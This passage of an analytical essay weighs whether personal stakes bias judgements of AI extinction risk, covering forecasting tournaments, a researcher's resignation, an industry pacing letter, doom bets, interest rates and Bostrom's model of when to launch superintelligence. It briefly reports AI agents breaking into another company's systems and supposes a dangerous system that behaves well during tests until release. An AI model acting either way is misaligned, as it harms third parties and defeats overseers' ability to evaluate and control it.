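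The short-term questions provide a better test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the groups on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and found that they had performed about equally well overall. If concern for their own subjects had badly distorted the experts' judgement in general, they should have done worse than people without that concern. The comparison could still have missed a bias that affected only forecasts about extinction.

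The groups did differ on AI. Experts had given the advances that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, while superforecasters had given them 9.7%. This doesn't rule out hype among the experts, because the comparison covers only advances that happened. Someone who had predicted every possible advance with certainty would have scored perfectly on it.

Judging which group forecast better overall also requires knowing what share of the possible advances in AI occurred. A common scoring method squares the difference between the probability given and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecast of 24.6% scores (1 − 0.246)², or 0.57, and a forecast of 9.7% scores 0.82. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.06 and 0.01. If the groups had given these same two probabilities to every possible advance, the experts, who gave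 the higher one, would have scored better overall only if more than about 17% of the advances had occurred. The figures for the advances that occurred therefore make it less likely that experts exaggerate AI progress because they profit from the excitement, but they can't rule it out.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* says the tournament was partly meant to test whether accurate short-term forecasters also give distinctive forecasts of existential risk. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, so their record gives no general reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction risk. However, the superforecasters expected less AI progress, which casts some doubt on their lower estimate of the danger, since more capable systems could be more dangerous.

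Disagreement about progress can also explain some of the disagreement about risk. Suppose two people accept the median estimates from the institute's 2026 survey, 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and consider only those two possibilities. One gives rapid progress a 20% chance, so her overall risk is

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%

The other gives it an 80% chance, so her overall risk estimate is 8.4%, more than twice as high, though neither of them has anything to gain and they agree completely about how dangerous each kind of progress would be. The gap between 3% and 0.38% is larger, about eightfold, so some further disagreement or bias is probably involved.

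### A resignation before the shares vested

Few people would make statements about AI that cost them money if their interests determined what they said. Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have owned any of his shares, Mills reported. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," Coxon said. Mills contrasted him with researchers elsewhere who had resigned over safety after years of work, when they presumably already owned their shares.

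Because he gave up his shares, he could not profit from them if warnings of doom make AI companies seem more valuable, and he had less reason to stay silent if such warnings make the companies less valuable. He would have lost little but time by waiting two more months, so greed does not easily explain why he left.

He still has interests, however. He kept shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. His resignation post accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, which could have lowered the value of those shares, or raised it if warnings do work as advertising. The post was viewed more than 115 million times and made him famous, which may benefit him at 27. He also differs less from researchers who left earlier than it seems, because a researcher who keeps her shares and then calls for a slowdown is also risking her own money.

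Giving up money is good evidence that Coxon means what he says, but it doesn't show that he is right. It is also poor evidence about what his colleagues think, because a researcher who considers the danger small and stays in her job doesn't make the news. Coxon told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about what competition might lead it to do. This is milder than his post, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly.

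*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. This went against his employer's obvious interest in appearing to have the problem under control. But it could still suit Hubinger himself, because his job is to make AI systems behave as people intend, and that job is more important the more serious the danger is.

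### A letter that companies could endorse

Six weeks before Coxon left, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and soon had more than 1,200. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They warned that AI capabilities might grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing progress.

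The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that they also disagreed with one another. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quoted Dean Ball of OpenAI as saying that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". An employee would have much less to lose by supporting such a slowdown than by supporting an immediate halt.

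Many signatories may still have expected some harm from signing. In the copy of the list that akrolsmir saved that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), 267 of the first 1,134 signatories had withheld their names. Anonymity protected them from disapproving managers, but it also meant they got no public credit.

Support for the open letter varied by employer. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi), Andrew Trask compares each company's number of signatures with its number of employees on LinkedIn.

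| Employer | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These percentages are weaker evidence than a survey would be, because someone who didn't sign may never have seen the letter, and LinkedIn is a rough guide to who works where. Even so, financial interest alone doesn't explain them well. Google has a large business outside AI, while Anthropic's value depends almost entirely on it, so Anthropic's staff probably have more to lose from a slowdown, yet they signed about five times as often. Selection could explain this if people who worry about AI prefer to work at Anthropic. Loyalty could also explain it, because Anthropic's chief executive and several co-founders had signed, which made signing safe there and perhaps expected.

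The companies' support is easier to reconcile with self-interest. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped shape the letter's wording and that pacing was "in everyone's interest". Supporting a joint slowdown can serve the companies' own interests because they face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies can each race or slow down. The table gives the value of each outcome to the first company, including its share of any disaster, and the second company's position is the same.

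| | Second company races | Second company slows down |
|---|---|---|
| First company races | 60 | 100 |
| First company slows down | 20 | 70 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 60, although both would get 70 if they slowed down together. A company that slowed down alone would lose 40, but one that helped bring about a binding agreement would gain 10. On these figures, a purely selfish company would endorse the letter and keep racing.

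The endorsements weren't necessarily insincere, because people can honestly support something that also benefits them. But unlike Coxon's resignation, they aren't examples of speaking against one's interest. The request to the US government also fitted what the companies had already said. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in June, Anthropic had called for the world to have the option to slow or pause AI development, while OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, rather than private companies acting alone, should decide the rules.

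Andreessen's bootlegger charge also requires that the companies would gain at their competitors' expense. Whether they would depends on rules nobody has written yet. Expensive licences for every developer would protect the largest companies from newcomers, while a limit on only the most advanced systems would hold the leaders back and let others catch up.

Individual leaders have gone further than the letter. Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). His judgement included OpenAI, but because it applied to every company, it did not put his own at a disadvantage. OpenAI also paused some of its development after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Unlike signing a letter, the pause delayed OpenAI's own work,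 but a company whose software has just attacked another business has legal and commercial reasons to stop, whatever its staff believe about extinction.

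## Does having more at stake make forecasts of catastrophe more accurate?

A personal stake can bias a forecast, but it might also make the forecaster more careful. Ben has a good reason to get the flood risk right, because he would lose $1,500 on average by talking himself out of insurance, while Ana has hardly any. In 1986 the economist Richard Thaler wrote that his colleagues used this idea to dismiss experiments on irrational behaviour: "If the stakes are large enough, people will get it right." Experiments with very large payments give little support to this view, which would imply that the people with the most to lose from AI might be the best judges of its dangers. The view is also harder to apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to reward an accurate warning.

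### A month's income for the right answer

*Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested Thaler's colleagues' claim on 1,236 college students in Nairobi, where a research budget could pay for unusually large rewards. For a correct answer, some students could earn a bonus of 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) and others 13,000 shillings, slightly more than the typical participant's monthly income.

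In one problem, 1% of women screened have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. Students had to estimate the chance that a woman with a positive result had cancer. Out of 1,000 women, 8 of the 10 with cancer would test positive, and so would about 95 of the 990 without it, so the answer is 8 in 103, or 7.8%. Most students gave a much higher figure because they ignored how rare the disease was. This error is called base-rate neglect, and Thomas finds it in the argument for the anthropic shadow.

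| Task | Correct with the small bonus | Correct with the large bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a tempting wrong answer | 38% | 48% |
| Base rates, given as percentages | 11% | 8% |
| Base rates, given as numbers of people | 25% | 33% |
| Testing a rule about coloured cards | 19% | 14% |
| Testing a rule about under-age drinkers | 59% | 62% |

The large bonus made students spend about 40% longer on each question, but only the improvement in the top row was statistically significant. In another task, students estimated quantities after seeing an irrelevant number, which influenced them just as much when the bonus was large. Enke and colleagues consulted experimental economists and Harvard students, who had expected the larger bonus to improve performance by about a quarter.

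Extra effort seems to help people reject a tempting answer, but it doesn't give them a method they lack. Forecasting an AI catastrophe is more like the cancer problem than a trick question, because the hard part is knowing how to weigh the evidence. But the students worked alone for about an hour, while someone with a lot at stake could spend months on a forecast and pay for help.

The bonus also gave the students a stake in being right. A woman who fears that AI will kill her has a stake in what happens rather than in being right, since an accurate forecast won't save her unless she can act on it. Someone would have to reward accuracy itself to give her a reason to be accurate.

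### Why a forecaster does best by reporting zero

Forecasting contests usually reward accuracy with a rule that makes honesty the best policy. Under the squared-error rule described earlier, a forecaster's penalty for reporting a probability p is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. If her real credence is q, she should expect an average penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

Under the Brier score, a forecaster's expected penalty is smallest when the probability she reports equals her credence. If her credence is 10%, she expects a penalty of 0.09 for reporting 10% and 0.10 for reporting zero.

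If the event is human extinction, nobody will be there to impose the penalty when it happens. Only the second term remains:

(1 − q)p²

If a forecaster can be penalised only when she survives, her expected penalty is smallest when she reports a zero probability of extinction, whatever she believes. With a squared-error penalty and a credence of 10%, she expects a penalty of 0.009 for reporting honestly and none for reporting zero. Even a forecaster who was 99% sure of extinction would score best by reporting zero. Replacing the penalty with a prize doesn't help if she can collect it only by surviving.

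Forecasts of human extinction can be scored only in futures where people survive. This is a selection effect on scoring, whereas the anthropic shadow is supposed to be a selection effect on evidence. If humanity survives, that still counts against a forecaster who gave extinction a 90% chance, just as it counted against the preacher who announced ten dooms. But forecasters know in advance that they can be penalized for a warning and not for a reassurance, which is a reason to doubt that they will report their beliefs honestly. This problem remains even though the argument for the anthropic shadow fails.

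Forecasters may still be honest out of principle, and contests can score them on events that people would live to see. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out such a wager. MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that US output per person, adjusted for inflation, would grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it wouldn't. Considering only expected winnings, MacAskill's side should accept if it thinks the chance of such growth is above 20% (60/300). It might want better odds, because extra money would probably matter less to people who had just become much richer. The bet can test beliefs about how fast AI will change the economy, but people who agree about growth can disagree about extinction.

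### Paying the pessimist first

People can bet on extinction if the optimist pays in advance. The pessimist can spend the money before the world ends, and if it doesn't end, she pays back more than she received. The economist Caplan (2017) published the terms of such a bet with Yudkowsky. Caplan paid $100 in January 2017, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. The world counts as surviving if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface.

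The credence at which this is a fair bet for the pessimist depends on how much more she values money now than money later. Suppose she would ordinarily exchange the two at a real interest rate of r per year, which means the rate after inflation, and that she will spend the $100 before 2030. She breaks even when her credence in doom is

p = 1 − (1 + r)^13 / 2

At a real interest rate of 1%, that is 43%, and at 3% it is 27%. At about 5.5% it falls to zero, because $100 would grow to $200 by 2030 anyway. Caplan therefore saw the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

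The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan, since no loan gets repaid if the world ends. If a pessimist can borrow $100 at a real rate of 3%, she will owe $147 in 2030 if the world survives and nothing if it doesn't. She should prefer that to owing $200, however likely she thinks doom is. A convinced pessimist with good credit could therefore turn the bet down, so even 27% isn't a reliable guide to what a pessimist believes.

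The price also has to cover the optimist's risk of not being repaid. If Caplan thought there was a 20% chance that Yudkowsky or his heirs wouldn't pay, his expected payout would be $160, a return of about 3.7% a year. One of Caplan's readers suggested that this risk might depend on Yudkowsky's beliefs, presumably because someone who expects the world to end has less reason to look after his finances.

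Yudkowsky said he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, so he made this bet as a joking attempt to use Caplan's luck to save the world. He said it did not necessarily represent a strong view about the probability.

Later bets involve clearer disagreements. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan reports paying Greg Colbourn $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 2030. Colbourn's loan was more expensive than Yudkowsky's because he had less time before he would have to repay double. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes another prepaid bet, running to the end of 2027. Colbourn thought AI with the full range of human abilities was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of causing doom. His opponent put the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million.

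Two people who disagree this much could agree on many different prices. Ignoring interest, someone with an 80% credence in doom should be willing to repay up to five times what he receives, while his opponent should be willing to accept slightly more than he paid. If they agree on double, the price shows only that the pessimist's credence is probably above 50%, and it might not show even that if he has an urgent use for the money. For example, a campaigner who thinks money spent on AI safety now will do three times as much good as it would in 2030 could accept the bet while agreeing with her opponent about the risk.

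### Marking forecasters against one another

Another approach is to reward forecasters before anyone knows the answer. In reciprocal scoring, they are paid for accurately predicting what another skilled group will say. If a forecaster reported a 5% chance of extinction by 2100, the organisers would compare that figure with the other group's median as soon as both groups had finished. The forecaster could be paid this year, so reporting zero would no longer be the safest choice.

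The method works best if she thinks the other group has the same evidence and will reason well. Her best prediction of their answer is then her own best estimate. But suppose her credence is 10% and she expects the other group to say 3%. She will earn most by reporting 3%, so the organisers will learn her prediction of the other group's answer instead of her own estimate of the risk.

If both groups make the same mistake, forecasters who make it will score well. Enke and colleagues told their students that the bonus for the cancer problem depended on matching an expert's forecast, and they used the correct answer, 7.8%, as that forecast. If they had paid students for matching another class's median answer, a student who worked out 7.8% would probably have lost the bonus to classmates who neglected the base rate. For forecasts of extinction, nobody has a correct answer to use as the expert's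 forecast.

Choosing groups with different training makes a shared mistake less likely, but it also gives each group less reason to expect the other to agree. The superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament stayed far apart even after months of discussion. An expert who knew this could earn a good score by reporting the superforecasters' low figure without believing it. Both groups might also copy a well-known survey result because each expected the other to.

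### What interest rates can reveal

If neither bets nor contests can extract honest forecasts, people's ordinary financial decisions might still reveal what they expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that anyone who expects AI to end the world has less reason to save for the future. So does anyone who expects AI to make her rich, because she will have plenty to spend later anyway. If enough people save less, borrowers have to offer more to attract the savings that remain, and real interest rates rise. In the simplest model,

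r = ρ + g/σ

where r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. The term ρ measures how heavily people discount the future, including the chance that they won't be there to enjoy it, and σ measures how willing they are to shift spending from one year to another.

With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%. If AI raised growth to 30%, Chow and colleagues' benchmark for a transformed economy, the rate would be 31%. An annual extinction risk of 5% would add about five percentage points to ρ and therefore to the rate. Share prices are harder to interpret, because extinction would make shares worthless while faster growth might raise their value.

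Some evidence supports each part of the argument. In several comparisons across many countries, Chow and colleagues found that a one-percentage-point rise in expected growth went with a rise of 0.2 to 1 point in real interest rates. But changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in rate changes. For the link between mortality and saving, they cite a study in Malawi, where people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. Extinction might discourage saving even more than an individual's death does, since a dying parent can still save for her children.

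A moderate risk of extinction would be hard to detect in real interest rates. Hinton's figure of 10% within a decade, spread evenly, is about 1% a year, so it would raise real rates by only about one percentage point even if every investor believed it. A 50% risk over the same period would raise them by about seven points, which would be much easier to detect.

The prospect of rapid growth doesn't always raise interest rates, because people save more when their future income becomes less certain, and those who expect AI to take their jobs may save more too. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" isn't a single thing, so its effect on rates is unclear. Chow and colleagues mention that new goods could keep money valuable to people who are already rich. These objections mostly concern growth. They don't weaken the argument about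 extinction, but they make it harder to conclude from low rates that investors expect neither doom nor great wealth.

### Rates up to 2026

When Chow and colleagues first set out the argument online, long-term real rates were low, so they thought that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly mistaken. The real yield (the return after inflation) on 30-year American government bonds has since risen, from −0.6% at the end of 2021 to 2.91% in July 2026, according to Richter (2026), in *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*. By 23 November it had reached 3.19%, according to the German article *US-Anleihen* (2026).

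Much of this rise can be explained without a change in beliefs about extinction. The 2021 figure was unusually low because the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, had been buying large quantities of these bonds, and yields rose when it stopped. Reuters' *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) also points to heavy borrowing by governments and AI companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, double the total for 2025. They borrowed largely to build data centres, so AI can raise interest rates even if lenders don't expect it to transform the economy or cause human extinction.

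In March 2026, when the 30-year real yield was 2.75%, Halperin still thought that markets did not expect transformative AI soon. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he said that rates were high by recent standards but far below what 30% growth would imply. He also accepted that it would be hard to tell from rates whether investors expected 5% growth instead of the usual 2% or 3%. A small annual risk of extinction must also be hard to detect from rates.

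Studying interest rates around particular dates better separates the effect of AI news from other influences. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined bond yields around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. The simple model predicts that yields would instead rise if such news made people expect either faster growth or extinction.

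Under that model, the average release lowered either expected annual growth by about 0.05 points or the annual probability of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that extra money is worthless) by about 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss less surprising explanations, such as that AI may enrich people who save most of what they earn. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung and Paron, likewise argues that falling yields need not mean lower hopes for growth. In earlier work, Kung and others suggested that good news about AI improves the government's finances and makes its bonds safer. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, so they don't show that investors find new AI models reassuring.

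A version of the scoring problem also affects market prices. Andrews and Farboodi point out that a payment after human extinction is worth nothing to investors now. Suppose investors come to believe there is a 20% chance of extinction before two investments pay out in 2040. If nothing else changes, both lose a fifth of their value and their relative price stays the same, so comparing their prices can't show how likely investors think extinction is. Comparing the value of money in 2040 with its value today might, which is why Chow and colleagues look at interest rates.

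An investor who expects extinction has little opportunity to correct market prices. She could bet that interest rates will rise, but she will profit only if other investors come to share her fear while there is still time to spend the money. Market prices may therefore be a worse guide to the risk of extinction than to the risk of a recession, because investors who correctly predict a recession can still spend their profits afterwards.

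### What a worried person's pension reveals

Critics sometimes take it as a sign of insincerity when someone who warns of extinction keeps paying into a pension. Suppose a woman has a fixed sum to divide between her working life and her retirement, and each doubling of her spending adds the same amount to her satisfaction. If her only reason to favour the present is the risk that AI will kill everyone before she retires, and her chance of avoiding this is s, she should save a share of

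s / (1 + s)

| Her credence that AI kills everyone before she retires | Share she should save |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |

A 10% risk of catastrophe hardly changes her plans. Even at 50%, she should save a third of the money, because spending it all would give her a 50% chance of ending up destitute. If she put the risk at 90% and still saved half, that would be some reason to doubt her figure, though her employer might be making the contributions automatically.

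How much people save may also reflect expectations about AI other than extinction. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which each household's share of the work done by AI depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, which gives people a reason to build up wealth beforehand. A woman who fears extinction might therefore save more than her neighbour, in case she survives into an economy where only the owners of AI earn much. Someone else may stop saving because he expects AI to make everyone rich.

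Changes in her saving would be better evidence than the amount she saves. If she raised her estimate of the risk from 10% to 50% while her expectations about work and growth stayed the same, the model implies she should save about 14 percentage points less. If her saving didn't change, she might not have taken the new estimate seriously, or she might not have got round to changing her pension.

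## How much AI risk would it be in a living person's interest to accept?

Once a woman has estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe as well as she can, she still has to decide how much risk to accept. Her stake properly counts in that decision, just as Ben's equipment counted when he decided whether to insure it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates the risk that people alive today should accept for the sake of longer and better lives. He arrives at 97% if the only choice is between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. The figure is much lower for people who can wait for safer AI, and lower still for those who care what happens after they die.

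Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which judges outcomes by how they affect particular people, in this case those already alive. An impersonal evaluation would also count everyone who might live later. Much of his earlier work took the impersonal view and stressed the enormous number of future lives that extinction would prevent.

### Now or never

Some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. His reason is that disease, ageing and other causes kill about 170,000 people every day. A superintelligence that shared people's aims might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

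In his simplest model, a launch kills everyone immediately with probability x and otherwise succeeds. Launching now gives living people more life on average, adjusted for its quality, if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the annual death rate without superintelligence and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch. The weights q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after launch. If the death rate stays at m, people have 1/m years left on average, so never launching is worth q₀/m₀ and launching is worth (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. The condition holds when launching is worth more.

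Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If a successful launch kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07% a year, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. With years of equal quality, the condition becomes

x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 0.97

If success added only 20 years, it would be

x < 1 − 40/60 = 0.33

These two cases differ only in the size of the benefit. Someone who considers them equally likely gets a threshold of 95%, because the 1,400 years make up most of the average. The threshold therefore depends heavily on whether AI has any real chance of defeating ageing.

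### What waiting buys

People could also launch later, after more safety research, but some would die while waiting. In Bostrom's model, 25 of every 1,000 people die each year. Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and the risk has fallen to 19%. Another year of research would save about 19 of the 1,000 from AI. But about 20 of the 25 who would die during that year would have survived a launch, so there is no longer any reason to wait.

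In general, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. (If research removes a fraction g each year, r is −ln(1 − g).) The table applies this formula to Bostrom's death rates.

| Share of the risk that research removes each year | Risk at which to launch | Best wait if the risk is 50% today |
|---|---|---|
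| 1% | 69% | None |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3% | 3.9 years |

Bostrom points out that both very slow and very fast progress in safety research favour an early launch. If progress is very slow, waiting barely reduces the risk, and if it is very fast, only a short wait is needed. But if the risk were extremely high and research did nothing to reduce it, it would be best never to launch.

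In the 5% row, people launch the AI while it still has a 32% chance of killing everyone. Waiting 50 years would cut that risk to below 4%, but by then 71% of the people now alive would have died of other causes. The wait would reduce the average remaining life of people now alive from 774 years to 414. Someone who also counted later generations would judge the wait very differently.

The model also overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. At 170,000 a day, about 62 million people die each year, which is less than 0.8% of a population of eight billion. Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5% would be right only if death rates didn't rise with age. This doesn't affect the now-or-never thresholds, which depend only on average remaining life. But if 0.8% replaces 2.5% in the timing formula, and research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the risk below which launching today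 is best falls from 19% to about 6%. That threshold would rise as today's population grew older.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. Bostrom represents this with a discount rate, usually 3% a year. He also considers the possibility that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life today.

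| Assumptions | Now-or-never threshold | Risk at which to launch if research removes 10% a year | Best wait if the risk is 50% today |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting, equal quality | 97% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 3% discounting, equal quality | 44% | 15% | 11.3 years |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good | 72% | 25% | 6.7 years |

Discounting more than halves the now-or-never threshold because most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future. Better lives after the launch raise the threshold again but have a limited effect on timing. While the risk is above 34%, people in the last row would do better to wait for safer AI, however good life after the launch might be, because they can enjoy that life only if they survive the launch.

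Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them at once. To represent this caution, Bostrom makes the value of a life proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74, a typical figure from research on people's health choices. Someone with these preferences would accept the toss only if winning multiplied her remaining lifespan by more than about 2.6. Superintelligence might multiply it by 35, so without discounting, her now-or-never threshold falls only from 97% to 93%. But nobody has ever had to choose between 40 years and 1,400, so research on ordinary lifespans may be a poor guide to such choices.

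### A pause near the end

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers could then study the real system and use it in their work. In his more elaborate model, they make very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for about another year, after which progress slows. The best pause before deployment usually lasts between a few months and a few years. He summarises the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and in some versions of the model it is better to reach AGI sooner so that this productive period begins earlier.

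This advice relies on an assumed schedule of progress, since nobody has yet measured how much safer a pause would make such a system. It also requires somebody to be able to pause. Bostrom says the leading company is at most a few months ahead, so a rival could soon overtake it if it paused.

He also considers testing the system during the pause. In this version, a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time, so people can launch sooner after a run of passes and wait longer after failures. But a dangerous system that recognised the tests might behave well until its release, and if safe and dangerous systems passed equally often, passing would be no evidence of safety.

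### The old, the sick and the young

Bostrom claims that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable, because they have less to lose and some of them might not live to see a later one. The table compares a woman of 80 with 10 years left and a woman of 25 with 60 years left. It treats each woman's death rate as constant and ignores discounting and differences in quality of life.

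| | Woman of 80 | Woman of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Now-or-never threshold if success gives 1,400 years | 99% | 96% |
| Now-or-never threshold if success adds 20 years | 67% | 25% |
| Best wait if the risk is 50% today, research removes 10% a year and success gives 1,400 years | 4 months | 12.7 years |

If the prize is enormous and the choice is now or never, both women should accept almost any risk. Age matters much more if the prize is modest or if they can wait.

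The conflict between young and old is probably larger than this. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch, people would die at the annual rate of healthy people aged 20 to 25 today. A healthy 25-year-old already has roughly that death rate, so launching this year would barely reduce her risk of dying from other causes. If she cares only about how long she lives, she should wait while the risk from AI is falling and her own death rate stays low. An 80-year-old is much more likely to die while waiting, so the same reasoning favours an earlier launch for her.

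Bostrom thinks family ties roughly cancel out, because grandparents and grandchildren care about each other. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, since many of them are old or ill. It would favour a later launch if people who reach about seventy have already had a full life. He rejects that idea because it may reflect the illness and loneliness of old age today, which a successful launch might remove.

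### Objections to the model's assumptions

Bostrom counts only living people and leaves out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as anthropic reasoning, simulations and the moral status of digital minds. He keeps to "mundane" ones that most educated people would recognise. He says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own. A badly designed pause, for example, might push AI development into military projects or turn into a permanent ban.

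Within those limits, readers have objected that he hardly considers how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence. He shows that a breakthrough would justify a longer delay, but he never estimates its probability. Suppose there is a 20% chance that ordinary research would give people the same 1,400 years. Their average remaining life without superintelligence would then be

0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 1,400 = 312 years

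and the now-or-never threshold would fall from 97% to 78%. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow. That is a reason to make the probability small, but it doesn't justify leaving it out.

Other readers pointed out that a failed launch might do something worse than kill people, such as leave them in permanent servitude. Like the objection about medicine, this is an objection to the model itself. If one failure in ten left everyone with 1,400 years of life as bad as life after a success would be good, the now-or-never threshold would fall to 88%.

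### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. One reader replied that the model would then equally permit killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. The average would be 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, still more than 40. Most people would find that trade monstrous. Yet a 97% chance of killing everyone is worse in one respect, because the 3% who survived the certain killing could have descendants.

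Bostrom answered that the formula shows when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that a lottery would produce very unequal lives. His first point is correct. The distinction between killing and allowing is less convincing, because a company that launched a system it expected to kill everyone would be doing more than allowing technology to advance.

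This objection applies even if the arithmetic is correct, because a gamble can increase every person's life expectancy and still be wrong to impose on people who haven't agreed to it. It also applies to the timing model, where the best launch time can carry a 32% risk.

### Future generations and consent

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to Bostrom's exclusion of future generations and to his narrow account of what living people want. Häggström himself cares about what happens to future generations, even though he won't be there to see it. He is 58, and if he has 25 years left, the now-or-never formula gives him a threshold of about 98%, but he still finds the case for rushing ahead abhorrent.

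Häggström also thinks the average person would refuse to accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey, so this is only a guess. But the model's best launch date would change even if people were less cautious than that. One reader tested what would happen if living people gave up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk is 50% today and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait without this sacrifice is 9.4 years. The sacrifice would let them wait almost 20 years, reducing the risk at launch from 19% to 6%.

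A separate question is who may take the gamble. Häggström thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom's comparison with surgery obscures this problem, because a patient normally decides for herself, while a company that launched superintelligence would be risking everyone's lives.

Häggström calls Bostrom's statement that he is considering only existing people "a kind of deniability clause", because it would let Bostrom disown a reckless recommendation as merely the result of a calculation. Bostrom replied online to similar criticism, saying that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth but that it may form part of a better view. He also argued that governments already give far more weight to their present citizens than to people in the distant future.

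It is reasonable to work out what one moral view implies, and the objections about future generations and consent concern the model's scope. The objection about preferences also challenges the model's claim to describe what is good for the living. Living people care about their children's futures and humanity's survival, so counting only the length and quality of their own lives leaves out some of their interests.

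### Projects that outlast a person

In his lectures *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) argues that people depend on humanity's survival more than they realise. He asks his audience to imagine living out their normal lives, knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects that few would be indifferent. If he is right, people care about more than their own experiences.

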